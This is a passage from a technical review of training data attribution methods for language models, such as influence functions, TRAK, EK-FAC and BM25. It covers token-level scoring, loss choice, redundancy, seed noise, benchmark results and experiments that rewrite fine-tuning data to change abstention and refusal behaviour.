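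The scores are also shifted by one position, because the output at each position predicts the next token. If the phrase "President George Washington" is influential because the model learned to predict "George", the high score falls on "President". The paper reports that the signs of individual token scores were hard to interpret and recommends the scores mainly for finding which part of a long document mattered.

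The same paper also defines token scores by erasure, in two versions, because a token is both an input to the model and a prediction target. Erasing a token as a target removes its term from the loss. Erasing it as an input sets its embedding to zero, a method the paper uses only for lack of a more satisfying one.

Berdoz and colleagues avoid the shift by comparing two copies of the model, one trained towards the query and the other away from it. A token's score is the absolute difference between its log-probabilities under the two copies. Because these scores have no sign, they don't generally add up to the absolute difference for the whole document.

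### Length changes the gradient

Whether token gradients are added or averaged affects which documents have large gradients. Chang and colleagues add them and report that long web passages tend to have larger gradients than single sentences. In *LESS*, Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) average them over the response and find instead that longer responses have smaller gradients.

Xia and colleagues selected 5% of about 270,000 instruction examples for each of three benchmarks and fine-tuned a model on each selection. The table gives the benchmark score, with the average length of the selected examples in brackets.

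| Benchmark | Random selection | Dot product | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 46.5 (105) | 47.3 (11) | 50.2 (15) |
| TydiQA | 52.7 (105) | 52.3 (20) | 56.2 (44) |
| BBH | 38.9 (105) | 37.4 (19) | 41.5 (101) |

With dot products, the selected examples were very short and worked about as well as random ones. Cosine similarity, which rescales gradients as TrackStar does, did better on all three benchmarks. On MMLU it still selected short examples, which may have been partly right because the answers there are single letters. Short answers dominate when gradients are averaged. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) instead describes the rescaling in LESS as a way to stop long answers from dominating, which would be the risk if gradients were added.

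To explain why averaged gradients shrink, Xia and colleagues consider a simple model in which each token's gradient is a part shared by the whole document plus independent noise. Averaging cancels the noise and leaves the shared part. If there were only noise, the averaged gradient's size would fall as 1/√T for T tokens, or tenfold between 100 and 10,000 tokens. *In Good GRACEs* (2025) measured a much slower decline, roughly 1/log T, which only halves it over that range. It suggests that longer texts contain a larger fraction of tokens that contribute little.

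Rescaling a gradient corrects its size but doesn't change its direction, which also depends on the example's length. *DeGMatch* (2026) cut up to 2,000 long reasoning examples to different lengths and measured how much of each gradient's squared size lay along the average direction of all the examples. The share was 3% at 256 tokens, 17% at 1,024 and 42% at 4,096. If every token's gradient were a common part plus independent noise, averaging alone would raise a share of 3% at 256 tokens to 11% at 1,024 and 33% at 4,096, so it could account for much of the rise. Long examples therefore have more similar gradients, which makes it harder to tell which one matters for a particular query.

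Xia and colleagues suggested averaging over only a few selected tokens in each example instead, but in 2024 they considered this to require too much computation for large models.

### A benchmark with known sources

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested that idea in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on documents about invented facts, so the model could only have learned each fact from the documents that state it. They call the benchmark CATT, for Controlled Attribution Benchmark.

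In one task, the model learns about made-up functions that always return the same value. For example, f7 returns v7 for any number. Another language model wrote the documents in seven styles, including tutorials and test code, and no document contains the phrase "the output of". The model is then given the query "The output of f7(67) is" to complete. In the second task, the model learns sorting rules for a depot. For example, a suitcase might go to the Birch queue if it has a red strap and to the Cedar queue otherwise. The query describes a new item, such as a valise, with a new combination of properties.

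Yu and colleagues varied the number of documents per fact. In the function task, they also added one distractor for every document. A distractor is a single line, such as "The output of g7(31) is v7", that matches the query's wording and ends with the right answer but concerns a different function.

Recall is the fraction of a fact's N documents that rank in the top N. The table shows recall on the function task with 50 facts and no distractors, where a random ranking would score 0.02. The standard version of TRAK compresses each gradient to 4,000 numbers, and the larger version keeps 126,976.

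| Documents per fact | Passes over each document in training | TRAK | TRAK, larger | EK-FAC | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 40 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.24 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 30 | 7 | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 4 | 0.07 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 1.00 |

Recall falls for both gradient methods as the number of documents per fact grows. Adding documents increased redundancy, but it also meant the model saw each one fewer times, because Yu and colleagues kept training at about 1,000 steps. Much of TRAK's sharp drop also comes from compression, since the larger version of TRAK still finds half of the documents at 50 per fact.

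Distractors lowered recall more, to 0.01 or less for TRAK at every size and to at most 0.18 for EK-FAC. On the sorting rules, which had no distractors, no gradient method's recall exceeded 0.32.

BM25 scored 1.00 on the sorting rules and at least 0.89 with distractors. It gives rare words more weight, and the name f7 appears only in the query and in the documents about f7. Each sorting rule likewise has its own property words, which the query repeats. Real facts rarely have such distinctive wording, and Yu and colleagues call for future benchmarks in which matching words isn't a reliable shortcut. BM25's success still shows that the documents contain clear evidence that the gradient scores miss.

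Superficial wording in the target examples affects gradient rankings too. In *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution*, Gu, Pang and Shen (2026) reworded these examples without changing their content. The sets of training examples that LESS selected for the different wordings overlapped by only 40% to 48% on average.

### How a few tokens get lost

Yu and colleagues looked at token scores to explain the low recall. Only a few tokens in a document carry the evidence for a fact, but the document's score also includes the scores of all the others.

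Averaging token scores over a document can hide the evidence in a few tokens. Suppose a document has 240 tokens. Three state the fact and score 2 each, while the rest have random scores that average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The total of the random scores has a standard deviation of about 7.7, so it can easily outweigh the 6 points of evidence. Averaging only the ten highest token scores gives about 1.4 for this document and 1.1 for one with no evidence, and each figure varies by chance by only about 0.1.

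In this example, the harm comes from including every token, not from dividing by 240. Adding and averaging rank documents of equal length identically.

### How the loss hides what the model has learned

The tokens that state a learned fact can also have very small gradients. The usual training loss, −log p for a correct token with probability p, is called cross-entropy. Yu and colleagues replace it with the negative log-odds, −log(p/(1 − p)), when they compute the documents' gradients. By the chain rule,

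∇(−log p) = −∇p / p

∇(−log(p/(1 − p))) = −∇p / (p(1 − p)).

Dividing the first by the second gives

cross-entropy gradient = (1 − p) × negative log-odds gradient.

For a given token, the cross-entropy and log-odds gradients point in the same direction and differ only in size. When the model gives the token probability p = 0.99, the cross-entropy gradient is 1% the size of the log-odds gradient. At p = 0.5 it is 50%, so relative to log-odds, cross-entropy gives a token the model is unsure of 50 times the weight of one it has learned well. As p approaches 1, the cross-entropy gradient shrinks to zero, while the size of the log-odds gradient, measured with respect to the model's final scores for the possible next tokens, always stays between 1 and √2.

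In the models trained with distractors, the average of 1 − p was about 0.007 to 0.009 for the documents that state the facts, so a probability of 0.99 is realistic. The average was about 0.17 to 0.20 for the distractors, whose endings are harder to predict.

We can also see from these numbers why TRAK failed badly with distractors. TRAK already computes gradients of the log-odds, but then multiplies each document's score by that document's average 1 − p to convert back to cross-entropy. This gives a distractor roughly 20 to 30 times the weight of a document that states the fact. Without the multiplication, the average recall of standard TRAK with distractors rises from 0.00 to 0.24.

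Changing the loss also changes which tokens score highest. In one document about a sorting rule, item names scored highest under cross-entropy, and the document ranked 1,499th out of 1,500. Under the log-odds, the queue names, which are the possible answers, scored highest, and the document ranked 12th.

The derivation that links the influence formula to removing a training document assumes the loss that the model minimised in training, which was cross-entropy. It no longer applies when the documents have a different loss, so the new score needs support from experiments.

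### What each change contributes

Yu and colleagues illustrate the two changes with gradient similarity on one model, trained on 50 documents per fact plus distractors. Recall was 0.01 when they used cross-entropy and every token. Keeping only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised it to 0.30, replacing cross-entropy with the log-odds but keeping every token raised it to 0.35, and making both changes raised it to 1.00.

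The next table averages over models with different numbers of documents per fact. CE stands for cross-entropy and LO for the negative log-odds.

| Task | Method | CE, mean | CE, top ten | LO, mean | LO, sum | LO, top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | Gradient similarity | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Functions | EK-FAC | 0.59 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Functions with distractors | Gradient similarity | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
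| Functions with distractors | EK-FAC | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Sorting rules | Gradient similarity | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Sorting rules | EK-FAC | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

Without distractors, the new loss does nearly all the work on the function task. Selecting tokens adds almost nothing once the loss has changed.

When distractors are present, most of the large apparent gain from selecting tokens comes from no longer dividing by document length. A distractor has about 12 tokens and an ordinary document about 240, so averaging divides the ordinary document's total by a number 20 times as large. Summing the token scores instead raises the recall of gradient similarity from 0.05 to 0.85, and selecting the top ten tokens adds another 14 points.

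The best evidence that irrelevant tokens obscure the signal comes from EK-FAC with cross-entropy on the function task. The task's documents are similar in length, and adding the token scores gives the same recall as averaging them, 0.59. Keeping only the ten highest token scores in each document raises recall to 0.89.

Together, the two changes raised the average recall of six methods across the three tasks by 35 (TrackStar) to 72 (gradient similarity) percentage points. TrackStar gained the least, partly because it did badly with distractors, where its recall with the top ten tokens was only 0.13. Selecting tokens doesn't undo TrackStar's rescaling, which depends on the whole document's gradient. Yu and colleagues suspect that this rescaling favours short documents but haven't checked.

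The paper also reports that the number of facts matters less than redundancy or distractors, but this isn't true of every method. With ten documents per fact, EK-FAC's original score found 67% of them when there were 50 facts and 22% when there were 100.

### Does removing the top documents matter more?

Recall measures whether a method finds the documents that state a fact, but not how the model would behave if trained without them. Yu and colleagues therefore ran a removal test on FTRACE-TREx, an existing benchmark built from sentences in Wikipedia abstracts. They fine-tuned mT5-small, an older model with 300 million parameters, on about 1.56 million examples and chose 50 facts it had learned. Each method ranked all the examples for each fact. They removed the same number of top-ranked examples for every method, up to 11,522 in total (0.7% of the data), and retrained the model with eight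 random seeds.

The table shows how many percentage points accuracy on the 50 facts fell at the largest removal, compared with models retrained on all the data.

| Method | Original score | Log-odds, all tokens | Log-odds, top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 8 | 40 | – |
| EK-FAC | 30 | 44 | 46 |
| Gradient similarity | 7 | 22 | 23 |

TRAK improves the most, by 4.9 times before rounding. The standard errors are 2 to 4 points, so the benefit of the new loss is clear for all three methods. Selecting the top ten tokens made little difference here, and at one smaller removal size it lowered the result for gradient similarity by 6 points. This fits the results on invented functions, where the loss also mattered more than token selection unless the documents differed greatly in length.

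Removing BM25's choices lowered accuracy by only 15 points, so high recall on the benchmark doesn't guarantee a large effect on the model.

With the new rankings, accuracy also fell by 8 to 15 points on facts of the same kind as the 50, such as other people's birthplaces. The top-ranked examples evidently include some that teach the model how to answer that kind of question. Accuracy on other kinds of facts hardly changed, which rules out general damage from having less data.

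### How far the result reaches

Yu and colleagues list several limitations. Every query on their benchmark has a one-token answer, while real outputs can run to thousands of tokens that depend on one another. The models learned a single task by fine-tuning, and the facts are artificial. The best number of tokens to keep varies, since the sorting rules need more than the functions, and it can't be tuned outside a benchmark because the true sources aren't known.

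The fine-tuning was also unusually harsh. It cut accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, from 49.5% to between 19.7% and 33.9% in the three models tested. A factor of 1 − p should do the most harm in models that have memorised their documents this thoroughly.

That may help explain a disagreement with Chang and colleagues, who compared several choices of f on their pretrained models and found that gradients of the ordinary loss worked best. Their unsuccessful test of TRAK also used log-odds gradients, but it kept TRAK's correction for each example as a whole, which Yu and colleagues drop. Chang and colleagues' models were trained for only two passes over their data, so they probably predicted most of its tokens with less confidence, which would make the factor 1 − p vary less between tokens. Nobody has tested whether the log-odds help at pretraining scale.

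## When does removing an example give a misleading answer?

Removing an example shows only what changes when that example is missing and everything else stays the same. People often want to know something broader, such as where a model learned a fact, so even a correct measurement can mislead them.

### Documents that stand in for each other

Suppose two training documents state the same fact, and either is enough to teach it. If one is deleted, the model still learns the fact from the other, so each has a leave-one-out effect of zero, the same as a document on an unrelated subject. Shapley values would give each document half the credit for teaching the fact.

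When two documents state the same fact, removing both reveals their effect, but the analyst has to know which documents to group. A dataset of 64,000 examples contains about two billion pairs, far too many to test by retraining. Grouping documents by similar wording can help, but it can miss pairs that state the same fact in very different words.

Averaging over random subsets requires no grouping. Suppose each document stays in the training set with probability p, and any one of m documents is enough to teach the fact. The average output with a given document present, minus the average with it absent, is

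(1 − p)^(m − 1).

For five documents, this is 0.06 when p is 0.5 and 0.41 when p is 0.2. Keeping fewer documents makes the redundant ones easier to detect. But each model then trains on only a fifth of the data, so it may behave quite differently from the model under study.

Giving each copy a share of the credit can still lead to bad decisions. Patel, Karimireddy and colleagues (2026) prove in *When do Score-Based Data Valuation Methods Work, and Why?* that choosing the top-scoring examples can produce a very poor selection, whether the scores are leave-one-out effects or Shapley values. A small version of their construction has four facts, each stated in three identical documents. The first fact is worth 1 and the others 0.9 each. The Shapley value is 1/3 for each document about the first fact and 0.3 for every other document. Choosing the three documents with the highest Shapley values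 therefore gives three copies of the first fact, worth 1 in total, although documents on three different facts would be worth up to 2.8. Every leave-one-out effect is zero, so choosing by those scores amounts to picking at random.

Choosing one document at a time and rescoring the rest after each choice avoids this mistake, because a second copy adds nothing once the first has been chosen. Patel and colleagues also recommend removing duplicates before scoring. Their proof concerns worst cases. Jia (2021) reports in *Scalability vs. Utility* that Shapley-based methods often outperform leave-one-out in practice.

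### Adding up scores to predict a group's effect

Influence functions can be used to estimate the effect of removing a group of examples by scoring each example once and adding up the scores, which takes little compute. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tested this method in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*. The predicted and actual effects correlated surprisingly well, even when the predictions were far from the actual values.

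Summed scores can be badly wrong about the effect of removing a group and still rank groups correctly. Take the mean of n numbers. If someone removes k of them, the summed scores predict (n − k)/n of the true change in the mean. When half of the numbers are removed, every prediction is half the true change, but the predictions still rank groups of that size perfectly.

Koh and colleagues warn that the strong correlation need not always hold. It can fail when the error differs from group to group. Suppose a model estimates a separate mean for a rare topic with four examples, 4, 4, 4 and 8. Removing the three 4s raises the mean from 5 to 8, but their scores add up to only 0.75, a quarter of the true change. For three examples from three different topics, each with a thousand examples, the summed scores would be off by about 0.1%. The summed scores can therefore rank a scattered group above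 a group of similar examples that has a much larger effect.

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, cite *Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu and colleagues, 2024) for this underestimate on groups of similar examples. Their own method adds a correction. Let u_i be H⁻¹∇L(z_i), which is n times the estimated change in the parameters from removing example i, and let u_S be the sum over a group S. Then

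change in query loss ≈ (1/n) ∇L(q)ᵀu_S + (1/(2n²)) u_SᵀH_q u_S,

where H_q is the curvature of the query's loss. The first term is the usual sum of scores. The second contains a term for every pair of examples, which is generally positive if removing either one would change the parameters in similar ways.

If a model estimates the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10, removing the 10 doesn't change its loss on a query of 3. The usual formula predicts a change of −1.5, and the corrected formula predicts −0.375.

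When several similar documents help with a query, their summed scores underestimate the harm of removing them all and overestimate the benefit of adding them all. In a two-class classifier, similar examples with the same label are redundant, but similar examples with different labels help more together than their summed scores predict.

Heo and colleagues tested the correction on six combinations of dataset and model. The largest model was the image classifier ResNet-9. They removed groups of examples chosen to be similar, retrained, and compared the measured effects with the predictions. For the usual sum, the rank correlation between the two ranged from strong on handwritten digits to near zero on the harder combinations. The correction raised the correlation by up to 0.67 and gave the best result on every combination. The second-order terms of Basu and colleagues, which instead refine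 the estimated change in parameters, gave unstable results.

The experiment on Llama-3.1-8B tested data selection instead of group removal. For each of seven tasks, the model was fine-tuned on 13,534 examples chosen from about 270,000. Choosing the examples with the highest individual influence gave an average score of 57.3, compared with 63.0 for a random selection. Choosing examples one at a time with the correction raised the average to 66.9. These results fit the explanation that top-ranked examples repeat one another, but they don't measure the effect of removing any group. The small image models give more direct evidence of redundancy, because the examples with the highest individual influence came from only a few classes.

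### Chance in training

Two training runs on the same data produce slightly different models, and the difference can be larger than the effect of removing one example.

Suppose the log-probability of an answer varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, and removing a document lowers it by 0.01. The difference between one run with the document and one without has a standard deviation of 0.14, which is 14 times the effect. Reducing the standard error to 0.005 would take 800 such pairs of runs.

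Using the same seed for both runs in a pair reduces the number of runs needed, because much of the randomness then cancels. If the difference within a pair has a standard deviation of 0.02, 16 pairs are enough.

Averaging a document's effect over seeds makes it a property of the training procedure rather than of one particular model. Patel and colleagues define the value of a set of training data as the average performance over all the random choices in training. They note that the noise from these choices can differ between subsets, for instance because training on very little data may fail altogether.

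*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec et al., 2025) aims to predict how the whole distribution of outputs over training runs depends on the data. An average can hide an important change. If a document moves the probability of an answer from 0.5 in every run to 0.1 in half of the runs and 0.9 in the other half, its average effect is zero, but it makes the result of training much less predictable.

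Sindlinger and colleagues cite this work as a reason to question the leave-one-out effect as a target. The objection is strongest against results from a single pair of runs. Averaging over many runs resolves it for someone choosing data for future models. The problem is harder when investigating an existing model, because that model came from one run, in which a document may have mattered more or less than it does on average.

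### When influence functions estimate something else

Even with unlimited seeds, influence scores for a neural network can disagree with retraining. Bae and colleagues (2022) argue in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that the scores approximate a different quantity, the proximal Bregman response function. To compute it for an example z, one starts from the trained parameters θ_s and finds the θ that minimises

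(1/n) Σ_i D_i(θ, θ_s) − (1/n) L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ_s‖².

D_i measures how far the model's output on training example i has moved from its current output, and λ is the damping constant. The second term raises the loss on z, while the other two limit how far the outputs and parameters move.

Suppose training on 1, 2, 3 and 10 stopped early, at θ = 3 instead of 4. With the squared loss used before and no damping, D_i is ½(θ − 3)² for every example. To remove the 10, set the slope to zero:

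(θ − 3) − ¼(θ − 10) = 0.

The solution is θ = 0.67, a change of −2.33. Training to the end would give 4 with the 10 and 2 without it, a change of −2. The response function would also give −2 if the original model had reached 4, so the early stop causes the whole disagreement in this example.

Zhu and Cangelosi attribute the disagreement between the scores and retraining in real networks to non-convex losses, different starting parameters, and the way training proceeds. The scores can still match the response function, so a low correlation with retraining doesn't prove that the calculation was poor.

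Whether leave-one-out retraining is the right reference depends on the use. The response function is suitable for finding mislabelled examples, because it describes what the finished model depends on. But it can't establish whether a model would have known a story without a publisher's book in its training data. Leave-one-out retraining remains the right standard there, because the question is about a model that never saw the book. A score that matches only the response function could give the wrong answer.

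### Prompts the model would rarely meet

Removing a demonstration from a prompt can change the model's output for reasons unrelated to the demonstration's content. The film prompt from the first section has two positive and two negative labels. Deleting "The cast is superb." leaves one positive and two negative. A model that favours the more common label would become less confident in "positive", whatever the deleted review said. Deletion also shortens the prompt, and because this was the last demonstration, a different one now comes immediately before the query.

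Each alternative to deletion avoids some of these side effects:

| Change to the demonstration | Length and positions | Labels the model can see | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete it | Change | One fewer | The score includes all these changes |
| Mask attention to it | Same positions, with a gap | One fewer | Ordinary prompts have no such gap |
| Replace the review with neutral text | About the same | Same | The label now follows unrelated text |
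| Replace it with another that has the same label | About the same | Same | The score depends on the substitute |

Averaging over several substitutes reduces the problem with the last method:

score of i = f(prompt) − average of f(prompt with i replaced by r),

where r runs over other demonstrations with the same label. This measures how much better a demonstration is than a typical one of its kind. If all the demonstrations are interchangeable, every score is zero, even if the model couldn't do the task without them. The method therefore suits someone choosing between demonstrations, but not someone asking whether demonstrations helped at all.

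The evidence on how much it matters how an example is removed is mixed and mostly comes from 2023 models. Qiu and colleagues replaced reviews with neutral sentences, which did little harm, so an unusual prompt isn't necessarily a problem. But *Not All Demonstration Examples are Equally Beneficial* favoured hiding labels over removing whole demonstrations, and the position effect reported in *DETAIL* suggests that moving the neighbouring demonstrations can affect a deletion score.

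These experiments show that removing a demonstration has side effects, but not how often they would change a ranking. An analyst can check this for a given prompt by ranking its demonstrations under both deletion and replacement, which takes only a few more runs of the model. If a demonstration scores high under deletion but not under replacement, the high score may come from its label or position.

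### Deleting, reweighting and rewriting the same examples

Removing an example can also mislead someone who wants to change a model's behaviour. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) compared several changes to the same influential fine-tuning examples. The main behaviour studied was abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no known answer or rests on a false premise.

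They used OLMo2-1B, Qwen3.5-2B, Gemma3-4B and OLMo2-7B, and fine-tuned each on 64,000 examples of instructions with responses. With EK-FAC, they ranked the examples by their estimated influence on abstention for 300 separate questions. They then took the 1,600 highest-ranked examples, which should encourage abstention, the 1,600 lowest-ranked, which should discourage it, and random sets of the same size. For each set, they made one of these changes and retrained from the same base model, with the data in the same order:

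- delete the examples
- double their weight in the loss
- replace their responses with refusals, drawn from 80 templates
- replace their responses with statements of compliance, drawn from 20 templates

Deleting or doubling the examples had unstable effects on abstention, with no reliable advantage over doing the same to random examples. Some effects were the opposite of what was predicted. Changing the number of examples or the size of the weight didn't produce a consistent pattern either.

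Rewriting the responses as refusals had a much clearer effect. The table gives the percentage of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained.

| Model | No change | Random examples rewritten | Highest-ranked rewritten | Lowest-ranked rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
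| OLMo2-7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

Rewriting the lowest-ranked examples gave the largest gain in three of the four models. Many of the influential examples contain questions the model should decline, and some of the original responses answer them anyway, so replacing those responses with refusals changes what the model learns. Not all of the extra refusals were correct. With the lowest-ranked examples rewritten, the share of Qwen3.5-2B's abstentions that were appropriate fell from 74.6% to 63.8%.

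Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment on OLMo2-7B, this time studying refusal of harmful requests. Scores are simple averages over five benchmarks of such requests. The unmodified data gave a score of 80.5%.

| Change | Highest-ranked | Lowest-ranked | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 79.2 | 79.8 | 77.2 |
| Doubled weight | 78.6 | 80.0 | 79.9 |
| Rewritten as refusals | 84.9 | 81.8 | 79.7 |
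| Rewritten as compliance | 45.5 | 54.9 | 54.9 |

Deleting the highest-ranked examples should have reduced refusals most, but it reduced them less than deleting random examples did. Doubling the weight of the highest-ranked examples slightly reduced refusals when it should have increased them. The differences are small and have no error estimates, so some may be due to chance.

Rewriting examples had much larger effects, but most of the drop from rewriting them as compliance came from the new text. Rewriting random examples this way lowered the average by 25.6 points. Choosing the highest-ranked examples added another 9.4 points to the drop, and choosing the lowest-ranked added nothing. Rewriting the highest-ranked examples as refusals also lowered the model's score on XSTest, which checks whether a model still answers harmless questions that sound dangerous, from 0.516 to 0.252.

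Luo and colleagues conclude that influence scores can identify good places to intervene even when deleting examples has little effect. The abstention results support this, because rewriting influential examples worked better than rewriting random ones. But a successful rewrite doesn't show that the original example taught the model much. As Luo and colleagues acknowledge, rewriting changes the example's gradient, so it doesn't test the influence function's prediction.

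Deletion may have had a weak effect because the other 62,400 examples teach the same behaviour, or because the influence scores are inaccurate. In the LoRIF experiment, removing highly ranked blocks of text had a large effect, but each query there was one passage. A general habit such as refusing probably depends on many more examples, so any 1,600 of them would be easier to replace.

### False negatives and false positives

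Redundancy mainly produces false negatives, because a document from which the model learned a fact scores zero if the model could have learned it from another document. Deletion can also miss examples that would change the model's behaviour if rewritten. The side effects of removing a demonstration from a prompt tend to produce false positives, because the demonstration can get credit for its label or position, but they can also cancel a real contribution.

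Chance produces both false positives and false negatives, but false positives are more likely at the top of a ranking. If 10,000 documents have no effect, the largest measured effect will typically be nearly four standard errors above zero. Measuring the top documents again with new seeds would expose most of these false positives.

The shifted target can also make influence scores too high or too low. A score can be high for a document that the finished model depends on, even if a retrained model would have learned the same thing from other documents. It can also be close to zero for a document that the model has learned almost perfectly, even if no other document had the same content.

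## Do the highest-ranked training examples contain what the model learned?

Suppose a model completes "Paris is the capital of" with "France". A training sentence that states this fact could rank high for the output, but so could examples that don't state it, such as "Lima is the capital of Peru", which shares the wording, or the dateline "Paris, 4 May", which shares only a name. Their scores don't show whether they helped the model produce "France" or whether the method just responded to the shared words.

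### Keyword matching finds supporting text more often

In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) proposed the first quantitative benchmark for finding the training examples that taught a model a fact. The gradient-based and embedding-based methods they tested both had lower precision than BM25. One obstacle they identified was saturation, in which examples that the model already predicts well have near-zero gradients.

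Early tests of this kind were easy because each query came with only about 300 distractors. The usual measure is the mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the position of the first supporting sentence. *TRAK* scored 0.401 in Chang and colleagues' version of this small setting, but almost zero when they searched millions of sentences.

Their own method, TrackStar, did much better but still trailed BM25. In searches of the full pretraining corpus, BM25 placed a supporting passage in its top ten for 84.5% of the facts, compared with 51.5% for TrackStar. The task suits keyword matching because the query contains both the subject and the answer, and a passage that states the fact usually does too.

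Sindlinger and colleagues review two other findings at this scale. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Ruis and colleagues used EK-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters and found that supporting documents reached the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) concludes, based on a reading of the top-ranked examples, that surface features affected the scores more than meaning did. Both papers suggest that influential examples become more abstract in larger models, so tests on small models may exaggerate the role of wording.

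A low rank for a document that supports a fact is hard to interpret unless we know whether the model learned the fact from it. Sindlinger and colleagues criticise earlier work for leaving this unknown, and they try to establish where the model learned the fact before testing the attribution scores.

### Training with and without the property

Their experiment has four steps:

1. Choose a property, such as reflexive pronouns, and separate the training sentences that contain it from the rest.
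2. Train one model on the whole corpus and another from scratch on the rest alone.
3. Keep the test queries that the full model gets right and the reduced model gets wrong.
4. Rank training sentences for those queries and count how many of the top ten contain the property.

The models use the GPT-2 architecture and were trained on 68 million, 130 million, 1.3 billion or 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed English text. The largest model has 356 million parameters.

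Four of the properties are grammatical: the use of quantifiers after "there", reflexive pronouns, wh-island effects (which concern the order of words in questions), and negative polarity items (words like "anymore" that normally need a negation or a question nearby). Each test pairs a correct sentence with an incorrect one, and the model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. Guessing would score 50%. The table shows accuracy for the models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens.

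| Property | Correct | Incorrect | Full model | Without the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | There are few cars. | There are all cars. | 98.1% | 91.3% |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself. | The boy hurt herself. | 75.0% | 49.9% |
| Wh-island effects | Which girls ran? | Which ran girls? | 58.7% | 44.5% |
| Negative polarity items | I'm not playing anymore. | I'm playing anymore. | 86.0% | 54.0% |

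Removing the sentences brought accuracy close to or below chance for every property except quantifiers. The researchers suspect that their filter missed some of the quantifier sentences.

On reflexive pronouns, the reduced model got 354 pairs wrong that the full model got right, but it also got 103 pairs right that the full model got wrong. Some of the 354 errors may therefore reflect ordinary variation between two training runs rather than the missing sentences. Variation is a much less likely explanation for quantifiers, where the corresponding numbers were 69 and 1.

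The factual tests use BEAR, a benchmark of 7,731 facts that link two names, such as Warsaw and Poland. For each fact, the model ranks an average of about 32 possible answers, and it counts as having learned the fact only if the right answer comes first under three different wordings. Sindlinger and colleagues considered only facts whose two names appear together in at least ten training sentences. That left 601 facts for the 5.6-billion-token corpus and 3,221 for a separate model trained on Wikipedia.

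For each fact the full model had learned, they removed every sentence containing both names, as well as sentences containing only one of the names if that name had fewer than 30,000 mentions. This had surprisingly little effect. The full Wikipedia model had learned 659 facts, and the reduced model still learned 398 of them, plus 158 that the full model had not. Removing "Warsaw", for example, can help a model name Prague as the Czech capital, because Warsaw no longer competes as an answer.

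The 398 surviving facts suggest that a model can often choose the right answer without training on a sentence that states it, although the filter may have missed some forms of the names. Given the 158 gains, some of the 261 losses probably had nothing to do with the sentences about those facts.

### What the rankings recovered

The main ranking subtracts a training sentence's influence on the incorrect test sentence from its influence on the correct one:

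contrast = influence on the correct sentence − influence on the incorrect sentence.

Without rescaling, this equals the influence on the difference between the two losses. "The boy hurt" adds the same amount to both losses, so it cancels, leaving only the difference between the losses on "himself" and "herself". The experiments rescale every gradient to length 1, which makes the cancellation approximate.

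The table gives the percentage of the top ten sentences that contain the property, for the largest model.

| Property | Queries | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | 69 | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 |
| Wh-island effects | 191 | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 |
| Negative polarity items | 33 | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 |
| Reflexive pronouns | 354 | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 |

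For facts, no method exceeded 35% on the general corpus or 26% on Wikipedia. These rates are still far above chance, because sentences about any one fact are a tiny share of the roughly 5 million ranked. K-FAC did best on all four grammatical properties, and TrackStar on facts. The paper calls gradient similarity consistently the weakest method, but on wh-island effects gradient similarity found more than twice as many relevant sentences as TrackStar.

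BM25 scored 100% on reflexive pronouns, matched the best influence method on wh-island effects and did worse on everything else. The design almost guaranteed the perfect score, because the two test sentences differ only in the pronoun and the researchers identified reflexive sentences by searching for those same pronouns. An influence method that only matched the distinguishing word would also have scored 100%. K-FAC scored 30%, so its influence scores must also reflect something else.

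The contrast puts BM25 at a disadvantage on facts. Subtracting "Paris is in Germany" from "Paris is in France" leaves only the two countries, so any sentence about France can rank high. BM25 improved substantially when it ranked sentences using only the correct statement, so its poor result here doesn't contradict the earlier comparisons, in which it found facts more often than gradient methods did.

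Someone investigating a real output rarely has a matching incorrect sentence to subtract. The influence methods gave similar results without one for quantifiers, wh-island effects and facts, but the subtraction was essential for reflexive pronouns and negative polarity items.

Some of the percentages depend heavily on how the researchers decided that a model had learned a query. When they divided each sentence's log-probability by its length, K-FAC's result for reflexive pronouns rose from 30% to 46%. Its result for negative polarity items fell from 51% to 28%, though only eight queries remained. The ranking of the methods didn't change. The recovery rate for wh-island effects could also be inaccurate, because the filter for them was unreliable. In a hand-checked sample, it found 62% of the true cases, and 62% of the sentences it selected were correct.

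### What the other top examples had in common with the query

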